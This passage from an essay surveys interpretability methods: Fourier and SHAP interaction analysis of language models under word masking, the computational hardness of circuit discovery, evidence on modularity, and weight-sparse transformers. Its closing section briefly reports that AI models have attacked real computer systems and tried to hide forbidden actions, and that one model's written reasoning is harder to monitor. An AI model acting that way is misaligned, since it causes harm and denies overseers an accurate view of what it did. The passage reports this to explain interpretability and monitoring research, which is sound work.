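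Additive networks also permit another kind of worst-case guarantee. A sufficient explanation is a set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision however the other inputs vary within an allowed range. Finding the smallest such set for a general network can take exponentially many calls to a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for additive networks that needs a number of calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. The algorithm first ranks the inputs by how far each could push the output towards the opposite decision, which requires verifying each small component separately. It then searches for the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that must stay fixed, which takes about ten calls for 1,000 inputs. The paper also shows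 that sampling can't replace verification, because a component can be positive at every sampled point and still dip far enough between them to reverse the decision.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that exact SHAP takes polynomial time for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, if the number of units per layer has a fixed limit. It remains hard for wide binarised networks, even those with only a few layers. Large language models are very wide and not additive, so any efficient way to compute SHAP for them has to rely on structure that training happened to produce.

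### Three words

To look for such structure, researchers treat the model's output on one text as a function of which words remain. Take the three-word review "Not bad. Fun!" and suppose a model gives these sentiment scores:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −2 |
| bad | −2 |
| fun | 2 |
| not, bad | 2 |
| not, fun | 0 |
| bad, fun | 0 |
| not, bad, fun | 4 |

Let a, b and c stand for "not", "bad" and "fun", with the value 1 if the word is kept and −1 if it is masked. The Fourier expansion writes the score as a sum of products of these signs:

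f = 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b + c + 1.5ab

There are eight possible products, one for each subset of the words, but three have a coefficient of zero. Each product's coefficient is the average, over the eight rows, of the score times that product. The degree of a term is the number of words in it. This function has degree 2, because no term contains all three words.

The Möbius expansion uses 1 for a kept word and 0 for a masked one, which turns each product into a logical "and":

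f = −2a − 2b + 2c + 6ab

Here "not" and "bad" each lower the score by 2, but their interaction adds 6. SHAP splits the 6 equally between them, so each word scores −2 + 3 = 1 and looks mildly positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with "Her acting never fails to impress". Scores for single words attribute positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" but don't show the double negative.

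The Fourier expansion makes errors easy to calculate. If each of the eight masks is equally likely, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant: 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.75. A surrogate is a simpler function meant to predict the model, and the usual measure of its faithfulness is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the output)

The best surrogate without interactions omits 1.5ab, so its R² is 1 − 2.25/3.75 = 0.4.

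A spectrum (the full list of coefficients) is sparse if most coefficients are near zero, and low-degree if the large ones involve few words. If no interaction in a 100-word text involves more than five words, the number of candidate coefficients falls from about 10³⁰ to 79 million. If only 200 of those matter, naming them takes about 5,000 bits. A method that gains a little information from each run might therefore need only thousands of runs, but it would have to find the 200 without knowing in advance which they are.

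### How SPEX finds the interactions

To avoid testing the candidates one by one, SPEX draws eight random masks and combines them in all 2⁸ = 256 ways. It then runs the model on the 256 masked texts. A Fourier transform of these outputs gives 256 totals, and every coefficient of the full expansion contributes to exactly one of them. If the spectrum is sparse, many totals contain one large coefficient and little else.

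To identify the words behind that coefficient, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen group of words flipped, restoring those that were masked and masking those that were kept. The coefficient stays the same size, but its sign changes if the interaction contains an odd number of the flipped words. For the pair "not" and "bad", flipping only "not" changes the sign, but flipping both words does not. Each repetition therefore shows whether the number of flipped words in the interaction is odd or even. Kang and colleagues choose the groups with an error-correcting code of a kind long used in digital communication. With this code, about 5 · log₂ n repetitions are enough to identify any interaction of up to five words, and interactions of fewer words can be identified even if some of the results are wrong.

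SPEX does this for three independent sets of 256 masks. Once it identifies a coefficient in one set, it subtracts that coefficient from the totals in the others, which may leave one of those totals with a single coefficient. It continues until it finds no new coefficients.

With these settings, Kang and colleagues needed 31,488 runs for each text with 93 to 215 inputs and 43,008 for each text with 974 to 1,992. About ten times as many inputs required little more than a third more runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give a round figure of 20,000 runs for 100 inputs.

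Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks, measuring R² on 10,000 random masks per text. In the first task, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews. In the other two, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from the HotpotQA and DROP collections.

| Task | Inputs per text | R² of SPEX | Best R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
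| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

On the longest reviews, SPEX found an average of only 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words, and they accounted for 71% of the variance. This is strong evidence that much of the variation in the output comes from a few interactions. The remaining 29% could come from a few interactions that SPEX failed to find or from a great many tiny ones, so the result does not show that the rest of the spectrum is zero. With an R² of 0.71, the typical error is still 54% of the output's standard deviation.

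The interactions sometimes make sense to a reader. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects to this kind of evidence because the annotators marked a set of passages without marking any logical relation between them. Agreement with their labels shows that SPEX picked relevant sentences, but not that people understand the interactions it reports.

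Kang and colleagues also altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, namely both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SPEX instead gave negative effects to many words in a closing remark about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the remark, if anything, supports the correct answer. The deletion is better evidence than a plausible story because it tests the explanation by changing the input.

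### Small interactions inside large ones

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Butler and colleagues found that strong interactions also usually contain other strong interactions, which reduces the number of runs needed. If "not", "bad" and "really" matter jointly, then pairs such as "not" and "bad" probably matter too.

They measured this by taking the k largest coefficients, removing one word at a time from each interaction, and checking whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the k largest. It was more than 80% of the time, for every k they tried. The test covered 20 samples from two tasks, film reviews with DistilBERT and image captions with CLIP. It could only include coefficients that SPEX had recovered, so it gives little evidence about interactions that SPEX tends to miss.

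ProxySPEX exploits this hierarchy in four steps:

1. Run the model on randomly masked versions of the input.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate those coefficients from the model's outputs.

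Decision trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. Once a tree has split on "not", it can easily fit a different effect for "bad" on each side.

On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the total speed-up was about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. About 200 of the coefficients extracted from the trees were as faithful as the full set. On four datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP, ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than a surrogate without interactions. The Llama models used for question answering were small by today's standards, though Butler and colleagues give their size as 8 billion parameters in the main text and 3 billion in the appendix.

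The method also works for parts of a model. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of 96 attention heads, the units that carry out self-attention, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ProxySPEX used the results from 5,000 such subsets to choose which heads to remove. Removing them reduced accuracy on history questions less than removing heads chosen by a method that scored each head separately. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered much more in deeper layers.

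The saving depends on the hierarchy. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random interactions of five inputs each, with none of the smaller interactions inside them. The boosted trees did poorly on it, even though it was very sparse.

ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which extracts interactions from trees without computation that grows exponentially with tree depth, and can add a correction estimated from the trees' errors. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and can handle thousands of features. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, again found that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large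 and the vast majority are close to zero.

### Why training might produce this structure

One explanation is that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. For a yes/no output, the average sensitivity is the expected number of single words whose removal or return would change the answer, starting from a random mask. If the two answers are coded as 1 and −1, it equals

Σ |T| · F(T)²

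where F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of the word set T and |T| is the number of words in it. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so a function cannot have low sensitivity and also put much of its weight on large interactions. For example, if the average sensitivity is 2, interactions of 20 or more words have at most 10% of the weight. A parity of 20 words, which changes its answer whenever any one of them changes, has a sensitivity of 20 and puts all its weight on a single 20-word interaction.

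Butler and colleagues cite proofs by Hahn and Rofin and by Abbe and co-authors that transformers tend toward low-degree functions, and a proof by Ren and co-authors that transformers have sparse spectra. Such results cannot hold for every possible network, since some networks compute parities, so the proofs must assume conditions on the weights or on how training found them. A user who wants a guarantee for a particular network has to check that it meets those conditions.

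Shallow decision trees have sparse spectra. A tree that tests at most d inputs before reaching an output has at most about 4^d non-zero coefficients, regardless of the total number of inputs. For d = 5, this bound is about 1,024, and a sum of ten such trees has at most ten times as many. If a model's response to masking is close to a small sum of shallow trees, its spectrum is therefore close to sparse. Boosted trees fit these responses well on some tasks, which is indirect evidence of such sparsity.

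Staircase learning could explain the hierarchy. Consider the function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where each x is 1 or −1. A learner can detect x₁ first because it correlates with the output by itself. Once the learner uses x₁, it can notice that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂, and then that this dependence varies with x₃. If the function were x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single input or pair would correlate with the output, and the learner would have no partial success to build on. Abbe and co-authors proved that a version of this staircase property is necessary and nearly sufficient for stochastic gradient descent to learn sparse functions with two-layer networks.

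That theorem concerns much simpler networks than language models. It also describes how a function varies across the training data, whereas SPEX and ProxySPEX measure how the output varies when words in a single text are masked. A staircase in the data makes a hierarchy under masking plausible, but neither implies the other without further assumptions.

### What an average over masks can miss

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two effects. One is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 only if ten other given words are all present. A surrogate that includes the single word and ignores the ten makes an error of 1 whenever all ten are present, which happens in one random mask out of 1,024. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.00098, the output's variance is 0.25098, and

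R² = 1 − 0.00098/0.25098 = 0.996

This is better than any result in the table for texts of more than 15 inputs. But for the complete text, which the user asked about, the model outputs 2 and the surrogate predicts 1.

None of the regularities above excludes the ten-word effect. As a yes/no function, it has an average sensitivity of only about 0.02, because changing one word matters only when the other nine are present. It is also perfectly hierarchical, because its Fourier expansion gives all 1,024 subsets of the ten words coefficients of the same size, 1/1,024, so the subsets of a strong interaction are as strong as the interaction itself. A method that keeps only the 200 largest coefficients would discard most of the effect. In the Möbius expansion, the same effect is a single coefficient of 1. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier expansion because the Möbius one can amplify small errors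 in the measured outputs, but the Fourier expansion makes this kind of effect harder to see.

More test masks help only up to a point. Among 10,000 random masks, about ten would contain all ten words, and errors on so few masks would barely affect R². With the 1,000 masks that Butler and colleagues used for each text, there is a 38% chance that none would contain all ten words. If the effect needed 20 words, even 10,000 masks would reveal it only about 1% of the time.

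A user could instead choose masks so that every number of kept words, from none to all ten, is equally likely. All ten words then appear together in one mask out of 11, and the error becomes obvious. But ten words have 1,024 patterns of presence and absence, so however the masks are chosen, at least one pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,024 or less. With the new masks, a pattern in which five particular words are present and the other five absent has a probability of 1 in 2,772, so an effect that needs this pattern is harder to detect than before.

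The correction in ProxySHAP is meant to recover what the trees missed, but it becomes unreliable for joint effects of many inputs. For Shapley interactions of k features out of n, Thies and colleagues prove an upper bound on its variance that grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. They advise using the correction for larger inputs only if the runs greatly outnumber n^(k−1). With 100 words, that means many more than 100 runs for pairs and many more than 10¹⁸ for groups of ten.

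A worst-case guarantee is possible if the user knows how many coefficients the surrogate's error can contain. If the error has at most k non-zero coefficients, then for every mask

largest error ≤ √k × (root mean squared error)

The ten-word effect reaches this limit exactly, with k equal to 1,024, a root mean squared error of 1/32, and a largest error of 1. For a 100-word text, the multiplier √k is at most 71 if the error contains only single words and pairs, about 8,900 if it contains interactions of up to five words, and about 10¹⁵ with no limit on degree. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for every mask under the five-word limit, the root mean squared error would have to be at most about 0.00001. The measured surrogates are far less accurate than that. The experiments show that large coefficients are rare, but they don't show that all interactions above some degree are absent.

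Even a perfect surrogate would cover only the versions of one text that masking can produce. Masking only removes words, so it cannot reveal a hidden trigger that is not already in the text.

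## Finding the smallest circuit: modularity

Masking words changes only a network's input, but an investigator who has the weights can also switch off parts of the network. Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components, called a circuit, that preserves a given behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off or held fixed. The components can be neurons, attention heads or single connections. If a dozen of them are enough for a language model to close quotation marks correctly, a person can study those twelve and ignore the rest for that behaviour. The impossibility results here concern the time it takes to find such a circuit.

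### Questions about inputs

The theory began with questions about inputs rather than components. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues proposed that one class of models is more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its models' decisions faster. They compared decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), perceptrons (which check whether a weighted sum passes a threshold) and ReLU networks.

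In the table, "fast" means the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution fast, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can instead check a proof that the answer is "no" fast. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, because even checking a proposed solution means solving a coNP problem.

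| Question about a yes/no model | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse this decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs, held fixed, guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

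These questions are never easier to answer for neural networks than for the other two classes, and are usually harder. Barceló and colleagues also proved that some of them are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

These questions cover every combination of inputs, including images that look like static. Counting only realistic inputs can make them harder to answer. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies this case by pairing the model with a detector that accepts realistic inputs and rejects the rest. Suppose a decision tree labels an image "0", and an investigator wants to know whether certain pixels guarantee that label. For the tree alone, this is fast to check. With the detector, the pixels also count as a guarantee if the detector rejects every way of filling in the other pixels that the tree would label "1". If the detector is a neural network, confirming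 this means proving that the network accepts nothing in a whole region of inputs, and the question becomes NP-hard.

The added difficulty comes from the detector. Amir and colleagues prove that when the model and the detector are both decision trees, they can be merged efficiently into one tree. Restricting attention to the data therefore helps if the data have a simple description, but the set of realistic photographs or texts probably doesn't have one.

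*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that a system may also have more than one smallest set of inputs that preserves all its decisions. This can happen only when some combinations of inputs never occur. For example, if two sensors always agree, the system can do without either one, but not both. Simas also tested a digit classifier whose input consists of 16 image blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its answers on 510 held-out images, but preserving them on all 4.3 billion combinations required 15.

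### Questions about components

Adolfi and colleagues extended this analysis from inputs to circuits. Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of plain layers of neurons and also make up a large part of every transformer. They distinguish circuits that match the network on known inputs from those that match it on every possible input.

| Task | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
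| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that is enough by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that, given their values from another input, switch the output to that input's | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check whether the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
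| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron it cannot lose | fast | open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | fast | open |

Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-hard, so there is no fast general way to learn whether they are common enough for a search to find one by chance.

Engineers routinely solve large instances of satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, so NP-complete problems can be solvable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that an investigator could translate the search for a circuit on known inputs into satisfiability. The all-inputs version has no such efficient translation unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

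A search can also be hard in general but easy when some quantity is small. Finding a circuit of ten neurons in a network of a million by trying every set of ten takes about 3 × 10⁵³ tests. If the difficulty depended only on the size of the circuit, an algorithm might need something like 2¹⁰ × 1,000,000 steps, or about a billion, which is easy. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm of this kind exists for sufficient circuits. The problem stays hard even if the circuit is small, shallow and narrow and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, all at once. They do not also restrict the width of the whole network, because a network that is both shallow and narrow is small enough to search exhaustively.

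Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help much either. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none lets the user make the percentage gap as small as they like. The check in the fifth row of the table is an exception, because it becomes feasible when the group of neurons is small. The all-inputs version also requires a small number of inputs.

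### The easy version

The sixth task in the table is easy and takes only a few tests. An investigator puts a million neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the behaviour survives, the investigator removes more, and if it fails, the investigator restores some, halving the uncertain range each time. After about 20 tests, this finds a point in the order where removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. The neurons that remain just before that point form a circuit with at least one indispensable member, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. The circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

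They use this result to explain the mixed record of practical methods. A well-known algorithm by Conmy and co-authors goes through a network's components and removes those that hardly affect the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues describe existing methods as either inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations. They instead treat the choice of connections as an optimisation problem and solve it by gradient descent. This scales to much larger models but doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit.

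### A circuit that only looks minimal

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how misleading a "minimal" circuit can be. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
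| v₆ | always 0 |

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. Switching off a component sets it to 0.

The full set of six is quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it, but v₆ is obviously useless. The smaller circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also has unnecessary components, because v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other and v₁ is correct by itself. An investigator who tests the components one by one will still conclude that all three are necessary, because removing any one of them gives the wrong output.

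Testing every subset would expose that mistake, but not the mistake of taking {v₂, v₄} for the smallest circuit. That circuit also outputs x₂, because x₁ cancels, and neither component can be removed. But it is twice the size of {v₁} and computes the answer differently.

The same problem affects tests that researchers use on language models. In a 2022 study of GPT-2, Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed criteria for whether a circuit is faithful, complete and minimal. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván showed that a circuit can meet all three criteria and contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. They also found incomplete circuits that become complete when components are removed.

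Removing components one by one can miss a smaller working circuit, because adding a component can break a circuit that works. In the toy network, {v₁} works, {v₁, v₂} fails and {v₁, v₂, v₃} works again. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components never breaks a circuit, one pass of single removals leaves a circuit with no smaller working circuit inside it. They also found that adding components never breaks a circuit if working circuits must give the right output for any combination of values the other components take within their reachable ranges.

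In the toy network, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is the only minimal circuit that meets this stricter demand, because a wrong value in any of these five components would flip the output. The minimal circuit is now unique, but it has five components instead of one.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to find circuits with guarantees. They join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small neighbourhood of chosen images. The algorithm removes a component only when this proof succeeds.

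They compared these circuits with ones that had been checked only on the images themselves. Each circuit covered three images.

| Images | Components in the network | Unverified circuit | Unverified circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Verified circuit | Time for a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
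| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Most of the unverified circuits did not match the network on some inputs very close to the images used to find them. Adding a few components fixed this, which is encouraging for anyone who wants guarantees.

The neighbourhoods are tiny, however. For the digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the verified circuit grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it hardly simplified the network. The circuit for the photographs also grew, to 65.6 of the 72 filters, when it had to tolerate any values that the other filters could reach in the neighbourhood.

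To see how far a circuit is from the smallest possible one, they looked for small groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. In some runs on the digit network, which has 31 neurons, the circuit found by removing components one at a time reached this limit, so it was provably the smallest. Worst-case hardness did not prevent an exact answer in those runs.

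This method is currently far from working on language models. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and a language model with 32 billion has about three million times as many. None of the four networks processes text or uses attention. Verification is itself NP-hard, and even on these networks between 1% and 5% of the robustness checks on unverified circuits timed out.

### How separate parts would help

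Searching for the smallest circuit one part of the network at a time is easy if the parts never exchange information. That condition is unrealistic, but the method can also work when the parts exchange a little information.

Suppose 300 components form a chain of 30 modules of ten, and each module passes only two yes/no signals to the next. The investigator wants the smallest circuit that preserves the output for one known input. Each module has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of components and four possible combinations of incoming signals, so recording which signals every subset sends on for every combination takes 30 × 1,024 × 4 = 122,880 small tests. The investigator can then work along the chain, keeping only the smallest circuit so far for each combination of signals. Trying all subsets of the 300 components would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests.

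The reduction in work depends on how much the modules communicate. With 20 signals between modules instead of two, the number of steps rises to about 32 billion. It rises just as much with two signals if one circuit has to work for ten inputs, because the investigator must track the signals for all ten together.

This calculation needs a strict limit on communication, and the usual modularity score Q doesn't provide one. Q compares total connection strengths, so a network can score well even if one weak connection between modules sometimes decides the output. The signals in real networks are also numbers rather than bits, so an investigator would have to round them and prove that the rounding errors stay small, which again requires a useful Lipschitz constant.

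The investigator also has to know where the modules are. Simas proves that checking for unnecessary inputs can take polynomial time when someone supplies a decomposition of the system, but finding the decomposition and confirming that it is correct take extra work. The digit classifier was built from decision trees, whose branches divide the inputs into boxes with one answer each, so Simas could check the boxes instead of 4.3 billion inputs.

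Adolfi and colleagues did not analyse any measure of modularity, so their theorems don't settle whether modularity would make circuit discovery feasible. They think trained networks might have some helpful structure, but they wrote in 2025 that the evidence so far was against it. They cited circuits that fail outside the data used to find them, and methods that give conflicting results.

### Evidence that trained networks are modular

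Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons of image classifiers into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. Trained networks were usually easier to divide this way than untrained ones, and often easier than copies with their weights shuffled, so the effect didn't come only from the sizes of the weights. But a network can be more modular than its shuffled copy and still have groups that are strongly connected to each other.

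We can't tell what a group of neurons does from its connections alone. So in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) froze the weights of trained networks and learned masks that keep only the weights needed for one function. They found that networks can devote particular weights to particular functions, but often fail to reuse those weights when the same function is needed again. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, with different weights. This duplication makes an explanation longer, but it doesn't make the two copies hard to separate.

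Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* that many neurons in transformers trained on text specialise in one kind of function, and that neurons with similar functions tend to cluster in the same groups. This grouping appeared early in training. Disturbing a group's activations mainly harmed the function it specialised in. But the group may also contribute slightly to other functions, so a guaranteed explanation of those functions can leave it out only if there is a bound on its effect.

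Circuits for narrow tasks can be small. Wang and colleagues used 26 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 to explain how it picks the right name to complete a certain type of sentence. Bhaskar and colleagues applied their own method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and found circuits that matched the full model's performance on one task with less than 0.04% of the connections between its components. This is good evidence that large models can do a narrow task with a small fraction of their parts. It does not show that these circuits are the smallest, or that different tasks use different parts, as modularity requires.

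According to testingthewaters, Goodfire studied a model that sends each token through only some of its parts and found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased its loss by only 2.9%. The remaining 8% may differ from token to token, so this is stronger evidence for small circuits on single inputs than for fixed modules.

### Evidence that their parts overlap

Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap, which they call superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe it as the idea that an ordinary model approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections. If so, modules may exist in the larger network without appearing as groups of neurons in the real one. The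 example with 30 modules would then apply only after someone had found the right set of features.

A single weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes. An explanation of the weight that is correct for one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

A model may not have a simple circuit for a task even when a short algorithm solves that task exactly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several language models do simple arithmetic with many neurons that each implement a rough rule, such as raising the probability of certain answers when an input falls within a certain range. Together, these rules produce the right answer. These neurons are a small part of the model, but an investigator cannot replace them with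 the method taught at school, because the model's errors depend on the rules it has learned.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output. Each network draws a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where people repeatedly chose the most interesting pictures and the software bred new networks from the ones that drew them. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in an evolved network often produced a meaningful change, such as opening the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained networks usually distorted several things at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation fractured and entangled, and suspect large models have it too.

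Their direct evidence comes only from very small networks that each draw one picture. But the comparison shows that two networks can compute almost the same function with very different internal organisation. A bias towards simple functions is therefore not enough to make a network modular, because modularity depends on how the weights implement the function.

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, compared trained networks with handcrafted ones on an even simpler task, deciding which quadrant of a plane a point lies in. The networks had 11 or 12 neurons after the inputs. Bleher suppressed groups of neurons and recorded which other neurons changed. The handcrafted networks had at most 23 such relations for one set of inputs, including those for single neurons and counting each ordering of a group separately. The trained networks had up to 365, and some involved five neurons at once.

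The random-network control suggests that training did not create this tangle. Untrained networks had about as many relations as trained ones, and for one of the two designs, five of 12 measurements on untrained networks exceeded the trained network's value for the same inputs. The tangle may be left over from the random starting weights, but training didn't remove it, so an investigator still has to deal with it.

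These studies provide stronger evidence that the parts of a trained network specialise than that they are separate. Parts often matter much more for some tasks than for others, but none of the studies gives an upper bound on how much information passes between the parts of a large language model. Without such a bound, or a theorem that uses a weaker kind of modularity, modularity does not restore a guarantee for circuit discovery.

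### Networks trained to be sparse

A developer can also build in this structure during training. Filan and colleagues found ways to train plain networks to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went further with transformers trained on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

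They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted equally well overall. Removing only the circuit's components severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily do the task without them.

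The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which type it is. An attention head then finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Only some of the components have the same meaning across all the training text.

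Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail. Long lists did cause failures, even with the whole model running, and did the same in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on a new kind of input is much stronger evidence for an explanation than matching the original examples well.

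*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined such models one weight at a time. The zero weights need no explanation, and a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, including the small language model Pythia-70m.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

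They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer, so that part of the computation can run in one model and part in the other. The results are preliminary. An explanation of the sparse model would apply to the ordinary one only as far as the translations are accurate, and training makes them accurate only on average.

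Sparsity alone does not remove the hardness of circuit discovery either. A network with few connections per neuron can still be impossible to divide into separate parts, for instance if the connections are placed at random. The search by Gao and colleagues uses gradient descent and sometimes leaves in unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand. They studied three circuits closely, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret.

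### Away from complete accounts

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the past year its priorities had shifted away from decomposing networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are turning out to be practical. The team had worked on the problem for years with full access to some of the most capable models, so it would probably have noticed if large language models could easily be separated into small circuits.

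The decision is weaker evidence about the theorems. Full explanations could be difficult because the search for circuits is hard, because the features overlap, or because the model has stored so much that even an easily found explanation would be too long to read. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to whether full explanations are possible. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes tools that inspect activations more urgent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* likewise explains the Google DeepMind team's earlier change of direction partly by the team's wish to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well.

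A team with urgent problems could make the same choice even if trained networks were modular enough to be fully explained ten years from now. The new tools still do not provide the missing guarantee. Anthropic already uses some of them in monitors for deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

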